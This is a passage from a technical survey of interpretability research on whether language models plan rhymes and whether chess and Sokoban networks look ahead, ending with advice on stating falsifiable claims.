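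Nainani and colleagues gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They count a feature as planning for a later word if it meets two conditions. The first, *future-token encoding*, requires the later word to rank in the top *K* of all the tokens that the feature directly promotes. The second, *precursor influence*, requires both the later word and the tokens leading up to it to change in the subtraction test from the first section.

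No feature met both conditions at any point in the line. Nainani and colleagues found two main groups among the approximately 26,000 feature activations that contributed to "habit", one for sounds such as "et" and one for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" itself mattered only at the last position. The researchers conclude that Gemma improvised, combining sound and theme at the last moment.

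This result may not contradict the Haiku result, because the two studies used different models, tools and definitions of planning. Nainani and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features much as transcoders do. Their autoencoders had about 426,000 features in total, compared with 30 million in Anthropic's transcoder, so Gemma could have had a plan that those features didn't capture.

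### Where is the rhyme stored?

Maar and colleagues avoided features altogether. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations at one position over 85 lines with each rhyme. They then added

1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

at that same position while the model read a new line. Gemma2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

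They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of them, and most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Ma and Rui found much the same by activation patching in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. For example, they copied activations from a run on a line ending in "fear" into a run on the same line ending in "fright", and the model completed the couplet with "someone would appear". The table gives the share of lines that took the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one position:

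| Model | Patched at the last word (%) | Patched at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at the single best layer redirected 63% of the rhymes. The 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts. Around layer 30, patching the last word stopped redirecting the rhyme and patching the line break started to. Ma and Rui traced this change to five attention heads, the components that copy information between positions. Changing only what these five heads copied from the last word to the line break redirected 57% of the rhymes.

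Ma and Rui also compared how well probes could predict the rhyming word from the line break and from the first word after it. In Gemma-3, the line break's advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, it was clearly above zero only in the largest model. So Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B have what they call a planning-compatible representation at the line break, but the line break isn't a causally active planning site, because patching it has almost no effect. A study that used only probes would have put the largest model in each family in the same category.

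The two teams therefore agree on most of the facts, yet Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" while Ma and Rui find a planning site at the line break in only one model. They disagree about how to interpret an effect at the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues count it as forward planning because activations at an earlier position influence a later word. Ma and Rui say these models simply keep drawing on the word they have to rhyme with.

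Ma and Rui's reading seems better for this result. Any model that rhymes has to use the last word of the first line, even if it improvises. Changing that word's activations in an early layer, where steering usually worked best, is much like replacing "fright" with "fear" in the prompt. An effect at the line break is more informative because the line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved or computed any rhyme information there.

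Even then, the model may only have copied the sound to be matched, which is already in the prompt. The first line does not determine which word with that sound, such as "rabbit", the model will use. Maar and colleagues tried to make models end a line with "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, by steering at the line break. On the one prompt they report, this changed the target word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

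The line break isn't essential in Gemma3 27B either. The model still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped later positions from reading only the line break or only the last word, but it failed when they blocked both.

Jacopin published the newest test in September 2026, on smaller models than before, namely Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen3. He suppressed the features for one rhyme and injected a feature for another, as in the Haiku experiment. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word, the intervention worked only at the final position or, in one case, the position before it. Random features also had their largest effects at the final position, though those effects were much weaker. An intervention can therefore work best at one position simply because that position has the most direct influence on the next word.

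When the model had to write the whole line, injecting a word at the line break made it the *first* word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin then copied all the activations at the line break from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme, instead of using features. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. This result is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on finding the right features. He describes it as a limit on where the Haiku finding applies, not a refutation.

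### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

A model might represent a rhyme in advance without using it to write the rest of the line. Hanna and Ameisen therefore test the two parts of their definition of planning separately. In *forward planning*, a representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to produce a context that suits the word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". This is backward planning only if the representation also helps to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was.

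One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 985 first lines. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time. In the larger models, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active late in the second line. These features lead the model to retrieve the sound it has to match from the end of the first line.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen intervened at the end of the first line, reversing the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different rhyme. The 14B model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The intervention also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line departed from the original sooner than a randomly resampled line did.

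But the new words did not lead to the new rhyme any better than the old ones. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both versions of the line and had the model supply it while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward but show little backward planning in couplets.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a similar test. They too removed the last word, but they also removed the first line, so the model had no sign that it was completing a couplet. Every model still supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

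Both teams tested Qwen3 models, so the difference between their tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen steer the model towards a rhyme, and a steered model may find one after almost any words, which would hide a small contribution from the context. Maar and colleagues test the context without the steering or the first line. Only the context can then lead the model to the rhyme, so they could detect a small contribution.

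Their test may also detect shared subject matter. Lines that end in "light", "night" or "bright" are often about light, so an average over such lines contains that topic as well as the sound. "Golden" makes "light" more likely even if the model chose "golden" without regard to sound. Steering towards words on the same topic with different sounds, such as "glow" and "dark", would help separate the effect of topic from that of sound.

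There is some direct evidence that information about the rhyme affects earlier words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read both the last word and the line break. They gave only these two heads their steered activations in four couplets where steering changed the middle of the line, for example from "every trick" to "sun and rain". This recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice of phrase.

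Hanna and Ameisen also saw hints of planning over short phrases. In some couplets, a "night" feature in the 14B model was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they used features like this to steer the model as it continued children's stories, only about 10% of the results contained the intended word, made sense and had a context adapted to the word.

### Keeping the model fixed

| Study | Models | What counts as planning | Main result for verse | Verdict |
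|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Choosing a possible last word early and writing towards it | An injected word ended the line 70% of the time | The model plans |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A feature promotes a later token, and subtracting it changes the next token, one in between and the later token | No feature qualified | The model improvises |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | An earlier representation influences the goal word, and the words in between make that word likelier | Steering worked at the last word in all models and clearly at the line break in two sizes of Gemma | All the models plan to some extent |
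| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | A representation causes a later word and a context that suits it | 40% took the new rhyme at 14B, but the new context suited it no better | Forward planning, with little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Patching activations at a position redirects the rhyme | A rate of 0.63 at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and little effect there in the others | One model has a planning site at the line break |
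| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6B–2.6B | A plan at the line break affects the rhyme | 11 of 1,260 rhymes changed, against 4 without intervention | No plan found at the line break |

Several of these studies tested the same models, or nearly the same ones:

- Gemma-2-2B. Nainani and colleagues found no plan in the version tuned to follow instructions, and Jacopin found none at the line break in the base version.
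- Gemma-3-27B. Steering and patching both redirect the rhyme from the line break.
- Qwen3. Three teams could redirect the rhyme of the larger models from the end of the first line. Of these, the two that tested the line break separately found little effect there, and Jacopin found none in the two smallest models.

Studies of the same model mostly report similar measurements, and much of their disagreement is about whether to call the results planning. The exception is Qwen3, for which tests produced different results on whether the words leading up to the rhyme prepare for it.

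Running the same test on different models can reveal real differences between them. Ma and Rui's patching at the line break redirected no rhymes in Gemma-3-12B and 67% in Gemma-3-27B. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the same test had almost no effect on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Maar and colleagues could also steer the smaller Gemma2 9B from the line break. Ma and Rui don't establish why Gemma-3-27B differs.

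No study has tested Haiku against the later definitions, so we don't know which of them it would meet. The models studied are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. Maar and colleagues found that signs of planning increase with model size, as did Hanna and Ameisen, so a negative result in a model with 2 billion parameters is weak evidence about today's leading models.

### Planning one word ahead

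Models can fail to meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, and on couplets they mostly did. The definition also excludes some findings that relied on probes. Hanna and Ameisen repeated an experiment in which Dong and colleagues used probes to predict which animal would appear in a story, and their probes also worked well on Llama-3-8B. They then replaced all the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that had produced a different animal. The story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time in every model tested. The activations that the probe read were therefore not enough to determine the animal, though it might still depend on earlier parts of the prompt.

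Their strongest positive results involve grammatical agreement. They gave the models 458 descriptions of professions and objects and checked whether they wrote "a" or "an" next. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14B model wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct. Removing features such as *accountant* made the models less likely to write "an" correctly, and multiplying those features by five helped models that had answered incorrectly. Strengthening random features did not help.

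One possible explanation is that the *accountant* direction happens to resemble the direction for "an". To check this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that *accountant* could only affect the output directly. The effect became much weaker, which suggests that *accountant* works largely through other features that promote the right article.

They found a similar pattern with "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue "is 1". Models from 8B upwards always chose the right verb. Smaller ones wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the answer to choose the verb. The method worked less well with the Spanish articles "el" and "la". No model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and changing the few planning features they found had little effect. In a small test of ten Chinese sentences, swapping features for the upcoming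 noun produced the new noun's measure word in up to 52% of cases.

Maar and colleagues found that steering at the end of a question could change the answer from "an eye" to "a heart". The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. They also asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. Steering made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they put "is" in the prompt instead of steering, it never answered "1", so the steering must have affected the number by some route other than the verb.

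These experiments are good evidence of goal-conditioned computation, but calling it planning is generous. A model trained to predict the next word has to predict "an" before "accountant", and the coming noun is the best clue. Hanna and Ameisen call this "simple planning" and argue that the model isn't just treating "an accountant" as one long word, because that wouldn't explain "is 1". This is a good reply, but the computation still extends only one word ahead.

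Nainani and colleagues' definition has a similar problem with code. They ran their test on 60 programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B had solved. In one, the model has to sort pairs by their second element, and after `sorted(marks` it writes `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. A feature that promotes "1" is already active at "sorted". When they subtracted this feature, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma. They conclude that the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1".

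But once the model has closed the bracket, it has nowhere to write the "1". The other changes that precursor influence requires then follow almost automatically. Any feature that makes the model add a sorting rule would pass the test, as long as "1" is among the tokens it promotes. A better test would replace the feature for "1" with one for "0". If the feature represents which element to sort by, the model should still write the same code, including the comma, but end with `x[0]`.

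The definitions also differ on which of these cases count. Nainani and colleagues' definition, read literally, excludes "an accountant" because there is no token between the two words that could change, although they say their criteria work at any distance. Ma and Rui look only at the rhyme, and their listed prompt pairs already include the opening words of the second line, so their test could not show an effect on those words.

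### Thresholds and undecided cases

Each definition also depends on numbers that the researchers choose. Nainani and colleagues' case studies accept a feature if the later token is among the ten it promotes most. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. If each of the 26,000 feature activations behind "habit" promoted ten tokens at random, we would expect about

26,000 × 10 / 256,000 ≈ 1

of them to promote any given later token by chance. For a passage with 20 different tokens still to come, that makes about 20 chance matches. Real features aren't random, but the team did find some that passed the whole test although only one of their ten tokens had anything to do with the task.

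Precursor influence is meant to rule out such accidents, but it requires only that subtraction has the right effects at one or more strengths. Nainani and colleagues tried a range of strengths, and their examples use coefficients from −60 to −100. Subtracting a large enough amount of almost any direction will change what a model writes. Repeating the test with random directions of the same size would show how often it gives a false positive.

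They address some of these problems with a "can't say" category. It covers cases where the later token already appears in the prompt, since the model might just be attending to it there, and cases where steering produces nonsense. In one example, subtracting a feature for an opening bracket made the model repeat the word "the". Without this category, they would have had to count that breakdown as planning.

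The category also makes the results harder to summarise. The method classified 13 of the 60 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. Planning accounts for 22% of all tasks, or 54% of labelled tasks.

One of the 13 may not belong there. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues say that the model plans to write "2", but their appendix lists the suppressed token as "1", which already appears in the prompt. If the appendix is right, this case would be a "can't say" under their own rule.

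Nainani and colleagues also compared this model with its base version, which had not been tuned to follow instructions. The base version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both a wrong continuation and the right one, and suppressing the features for the wrong one led it to the correct formula. The researchers infer that tuning helps a model choose between plans that the base model already forms. The base version may also have solved fewer of the planning tasks because they were harder.

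Jacopin shows that results can depend heavily on the steering strength and on the scale used to measure the effect. The Haiku study gave no numerical steering strength, and the best setting in his experiments ranged from 1 to 25. In one Qwen3 model, an intervention made the target word 157 times more likely, but raised its probability only to about 4.5 in a million. He therefore reports the probability alongside the ratio, and calls an effect behavioural only if the probability reaches 0.1.

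## When does a game-playing network count as looking ahead?

A game-playing network looks ahead if it computes where possible moves would lead and uses the result to choose its next move. Representing a later move, as some language models represent a rhyme before they reach it, isn't enough, because a network can pursue a goal without computing what will happen on the way. Choosing the same move as look-ahead would isn't enough either, because the network may have learned a rule that picks that move. The best evidence of look-ahead comes from networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

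### Planning with and without an explicit model

According to Bush and colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers have usually said that an agent plans when making a decision if it consults an explicit world model and selects the actions with the best predicted long-term results. MuZero, for example, runs a tree search on a learned model of its game. This definition is easy to apply because an engineer can point to the model and the search. But it excludes every model-free agent, whatever the agent has learned to do internally.

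Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They chose instead to judge planning by behaviour, expecting an agent that plans to handle new situations, learn from relatively little data and perform better with extra computation time.

Bush and colleagues use a definition between these two. The agent must form, evaluate and act on plans, but it can predict their consequences by any method. A network can therefore count as planning even if it predicts only where one box will go and never represents the whole board. So can an agent that considers a single plan, or one that often acts against its plan. Evaluation is the difficult condition to test, because a network can reject bad plans without predicting anything.

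Suppose an agent stands at a fork in a maze and can see the whole maze from above. Two changes to the maze help to show how it chooses a branch:

| How the agent chooses | The exit moves to the other side | A wall blocks the chosen branch far from the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rule: take the wider branch | Same choice | Same choice |
| Goal-conditioned: take the branch that points towards the exit | New choice | Same choice |
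| Look-ahead: trace where each branch leads | New choice | New choice |

A better rule could pass both tests. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that solves mazes without loops by marking dead ends and passing the marks back to the junctions. A junction becomes negative if all the marks that reach it are negative, and positive if at least one is positive. Eventually only the route remains. The network never tries out a move, yet it would respond correctly to both changes in the table. Adding a side passage that ends in a loop could distinguish its rule from a search. The rule would have no dead end to start filling from, while a search would find that the passage doesn't lead to the goal.

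### A future square in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external search. Its policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, without running the search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes how such networks learn to imitate the search by matching how often it visited each move. Training therefore rewards a network for reproducing the results of a search, whether or not the network itself looks ahead.

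In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a 15-layer version of this policy network. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move and a best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as a move. They removed the puzzles that a weaker network could solve, then those that Leela failed to solve, which left about 22,500.

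In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook goes to h4 with checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. Leela has a separate list of activations for each square, so the researchers could test this with activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from Leela's run on the changed position into its run on the original.

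Patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88 in layer 10. This would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the third move's square, the changed square and the first move's own square, the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found attention heads that seem to carry this information:

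- One head, L12H12, often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Blocking this one connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together.
- Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. There are 29 "rook heads", for instance, which connect squares that a rook could move between. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from its landing square. This kind of intervention, matched to the piece, reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

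A probe given the first move's square predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random weights.

These results are much stronger evidence of looking ahead than decoding later words from a language model, because the information about the later move affects Leela's choice of the current one. The piece-specific result is the most informative because it suggests that Leela uses the same heads in many positions to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

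### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching showed that the fifth move's square mattered in most types of puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move's square better than probes on a random network did, but their accuracy was low.

Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a "112" puzzle, the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the third move goes elsewhere, while in a "123" puzzle all three moves land on different squares. Head L12H12 mattered most for 112 puzzles, but no single head mattered much for 123 puzzles. L12H12 also responded more strongly when the line ended in checkmate. A general look-ahead procedure shouldn't depend so much on whether the opponent captures the piece that just moved, although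 a network might spread the same procedure across different heads. But L12H12 responded to the same pattern of squares when it occurred later in the line, which is some evidence of a reusable mechanism.

To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network rated about equally likely. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Leela therefore uses information about the future of both lines, but this doesn't show that it compares their outcomes. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the others'. Two separate pattern detectors, one for each line, could produce the same result. Cruz says he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

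### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

Jenner and colleagues kept 2.5% of the puzzles they started with. They chose positions where look-ahead seemed most likely, and they say they don't claim that Leela uses it everywhere. Their filters also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, and the results were weaker when the squares differed.

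In an online exchange with Jenner, *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, a critic argues that removing puzzles a weaker network can solve excludes the simple heuristics that network has learned, but the stronger network may have learned more patterns. For example, a network could learn that a knight move to g6 often wins when the enemy king is on h8, the king can't escape to g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn exceptions, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4. Its choice of move would then depend on information about h4, so patching that square would disrupt the choice even though the network never works through the line.

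The critic proposes an experiment to test whether a network looks ahead or has only memorised which patterns lead to checkmate. The network would learn to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate, but its checkmate training would leave out one tactical pattern. When tested on that pattern, a network that looks ahead could play through the moves it predicts and recognise the final position as checkmate, whereas one that had only memorised patterns would fail.

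Jenner replies that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on a spectrum. A rule might apply only to rook checkmates on h4, to all rook checkmates on the h-file, or to rook checkmates anywhere. He places Leela somewhere in the middle and expects a network to generalise correctly if the missing pattern is narrow, especially if both predictions share most of their computation. The experiment would therefore be more informative if researchers removed broader and broader patterns and said beforehand how far a network that looks ahead should generalise.

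*Evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural* tries a different test on 1,895 composed puzzles, each with one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly over half of them. It did no worse on deep checkmates than on shallow ones, although deeper ones are usually harder for a search. Its estimated chance of winning was only about 40% when it found the first move of a checkmate, compared with 30% when it didn't, whereas a player who had seen the checkmate would be far more confident.

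Jenner suspects that these puzzles were so hard that Leela often found the first move because it looked natural. His own dataset reduced this problem by excluding moves that the weaker network also found. The composed puzzles are good evidence that Leela often gets the right move without seeing why it wins. But the article about them goes too far in ruling out a substantial role for calculation when Leela solves puzzles, especially since it also accepts that look-ahead might contribute occasionally.

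Another useful control would be to run the patching tests on a network that certainly doesn't look ahead. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) constructs networks for Connect Four and Othello directly from ranked heuristics. They beat a random player in 86% to nearly 100% of games but lost all 1,600 games against programs that searched ahead. If patching a future move's square also affected such a network's output, the same result in Leela would be weaker evidence of look-ahead.

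### Finding the right move and playing another

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so they couldn't say what happens when it fails. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out which move the network ranked highest after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move highest but the final output was a different move.

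The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these "forgotten" puzzles. In 61.6% of them, blocking head L12H12's connection between the third and first moves had a larger effect than blocking all its other connections. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

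Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead works normally in these positions and that a learned preference for safe play overrides it. The steering result is good evidence for the override. But they identified look-ahead with the same tests as before, so the pattern explanation remains possible, because one set of patterns could favour the sacrifice and another could outweigh it. Either way, finding a look-ahead mechanism in a network doesn't show how often it determines the move. About half of the forgotten checkmates were only three moves deep, which even a very short reliable search would have found.

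### Thinking time in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Guez and colleagues trained a network called a DRC on these puzzles by model-free reinforcement learning. Its activations form grids that match the board, and it runs its three layers three times before each move.

The DRC solved 99% of new levels, compared with 56% to 84% for three networks with built-in planning structures. Its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of the four used in training. But an ordinary feedforward network, which has no memory from one step to the next, solved 96% of the standard levels, so a high success rate is weak evidence of how a network solves them.

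Improvement from extra steps before moving is more specific evidence of looking ahead. When Guez and colleagues made the DRC wait for up to ten steps before moving, it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. However, the maze network that fills dead ends would also benefit from extra steps, because its marks need time to spread. To find out whether the DRC was looking ahead, researchers had to examine what changed inside it while it waited.

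Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the planned box movements they could decode from the network became longer and more accurate as it waited before moving. Waiting helped most in levels with long solutions. In levels that the network solved only with six extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without those steps.

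The network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, apparently to gain time for computation. It usually does this near the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. In another test, the researchers replaced circles with waiting time of the same length, and the network then followed its original path for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels. Waiting therefore seems to serve the same purpose as walking in a circle.

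### Reading and changing a plan

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict "never" for either. Together, the predictions map the agent's intended route. The probes predicted far better from the network's activations than from the board itself, and five extra thinking steps improved their predictions.

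To test whether the network uses this map, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and its direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route:

| Route changed | Directions added | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) |
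|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | From the probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| The agent's | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| A box's | From the probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| A box's | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that the network forms a plan and acts on it, which satisfies two of the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set. But a network that only followed a route it was given would pass the same test. Their evidence for the remaining condition, evaluation, is mostly examples in which the network starts to plan a route that won't work and then changes it. A stronger test would leave the plan unchanged and make the network represent an obstacle further along the route. If the network then abandoned the first push, the expected consequence must have affected its decision.

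Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues could redirect boxes on hard levels by intervening on the network, but usually not when the new push would obviously leave a box stuck. This may be because the network was checking the consequences of the push. The researchers suggest another possible reason: they changed only one square, so the rest of the network still contained the old plan.

They also distinguished a plan from a search. A network has a "causally represented plan" if a simple probe can read its future actions from its activations and changing those activations changes the actions to match. A network can have such a plan without looking ahead, whereas a search compares several plans by their predicted outcomes. They were confident that the DRC had a plan, but concluded with low confidence that it did not search, because they could not find a representation of each plan's value, and the levels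 that needed more thinking time weren't those where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. The DRC could still have used a different kind of search.

### How a route grows on a small grid

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. Each layer of the DRC has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The paper identifies many of these as "path channels". In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value on a square represents a future push of a box from that square to the right. The network updates these values with kernels, small grids of weights that combine the values of neighbouring squares.

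Consider a simplified part of a level with nine squares and walls around it, ignoring where the agent must stand to push:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (box) | B | C |
| D | E | F |
| G | H | I (target) |

There are two equally short routes around the edge. The box can go down to G and then right to I, or right to C and then down to I. In an idealised version of the mechanism, the channels develop as follows:

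| Stage | Squares active in "down" | Squares active in "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the box and the target | A, F | A, H |
| Extend both ends | A, D, C, F | A, B, G, H |
| Choose "down" at A | A, D | G, H |

At the start, the network marks both possible pushes from A. It also marks the two pushes that would bring a box onto the target, down from F and right from H. Kernels then extend each route by one square. A box pushed down from A would land on D, so a forward kernel activates "down" there. A backward kernel, working from the target, activates "right" on G because pushing right from G would bring the box to H. Other kernels connect the two directions at the corner. Negative signals from walls and the target stop the routes from extending too far.

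The box can't go both down and right from A, so the two channels suppress each other until the stronger one dominates. In the DRC, the weights slightly favour down over right, which breaks the tie. The extension kernels then spread the result along the routes, and the weaker route fades. In a similar level, both routes stayed active when the researchers removed the connections between the two channels.

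Now suppose there is a wall on H. The network can no longer push the box right from G, so "right" becomes negative there. The kernels carry the negative value back to D and then to A, so the network's first push is right instead of down, even though the wall would have blocked only the third push on the downward route.

This mechanism meets the definition of look-ahead at the start of this section. The kernels contain part of a model of the game, because they encode where a box lands after each push, and the result affects which push the network makes. The evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the network's weights as well as its activations. Erasing the stored values in the network's 59 path channels reduced its success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The team also found the same kinds of kernels in four networks it trained separately.

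Whether the DRC searches is less clear. It keeps two routes active at once and selects one, which the 2024 study had not found. But it doesn't seem to calculate how good each route is. Its activations don't reflect the penalty for each step, and it tends to prefer a shorter route because that route connects to the target sooner. This is a limited search if how strongly a route is activated counts as its predicted value, but not if search requires a separate estimate of each outcome.

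Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues go further and call the DRC a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. *Pacing Outside the Box* had already used the term for this kind of network in 2024, when the team was studying its planning from the outside. The newer evidence supports the label much better, but a system can qualify for it easily. The maze study calls even the dead-end filler "technically a learned optimizer", though it notes that the filler can pursue few goals.

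A rival explanation for the DRC's success is that it grows a route for each box as if the other boxes would stay where they are. Researchers could test this on levels where the shortest route for one box would trap another. A network that predicted the combined result would choose a different route or order from the start. The DRC benefits from thinking time, which suggests that it can avoid some of these traps, but the kernels in the example explain only how it finds a route for one box.

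The mechanism also has a limited range. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues adapted the DRC to larger boards and tested it on long but simple zigzag paths. It solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however much time it had, whereas an ordinary search would have reached the end given enough time. The later study got the original network to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4, which suggests that the network's representation of long routes had been weakening before their two ends could meet.

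## What must a claim state before a result could refute it?

Before running a test, researchers have to state which sense of "world model" or "planning" they mean, what they will measure, what they will compare it with, and which result would show that they were wrong. It is hard to make the claim narrow enough to refute while keeping it close enough to the original idea to be worth testing.

### From a slogan to a prediction

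In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) take a hypothesis about neurons that respond selectively to a single feature, such as curves in an image, and improve it in stages.

| Strength | Hypothesis | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how a network functions | Any idea of what it would mean for them not to be the "foundation" |
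| Weak | If selectivity is important, the network should contain selective neurons | A baseline, since some would turn up by chance |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy | A rival explanation to compare it with |
| Strong | Removing curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, removing those directions should lower it further | The size of the drop |

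The claim that a network has a world model is vague. The claim that a probe can find the Othello board in a network's activations is more specific but still weak, because finding the board there rarely shows whether the network uses it. The editing experiments on Othello-GPT tested the much stronger claim that changing one disc in the network's internal representation of the board would make it predict the legal moves for the new board.

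Even a causal claim can be too vague to test. Radford and colleagues changed the tone of generated reviews by fixing the value of the sentiment neuron. But according to Leavitt and Morcos, Donnelly and Roegiest later removed the neuron and found that the network could still detect and label sentiment almost as well. Both results can be right, because the neuron may be enough to change the tone while other activations also carry sentiment. If researchers say only that the network "uses" the neuron, the first experiment seems to confirm the claim and the second to refute it. They need to say whether they mean the neuron is sufficient or necessary, and for which task.

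### The checklist

A team should fix these things before the experiment:

- The sense: decodable state, causal state, dynamics, anticipation, goal-conditioned computation, look-ahead or search.
- The variables: what the network should represent, and in how much detail. "The board" could mean the contents of all 64 squares or only which moves are legal.
- The permitted readouts or maps: the kind and size of the probe or alignment map, its training data, and the layers and positions where the team may look.
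- The baseline and control network: how well the same method does on the input alone and on an untrained network. A network built to contain the mechanism is also useful, because it shows whether the test can detect it.
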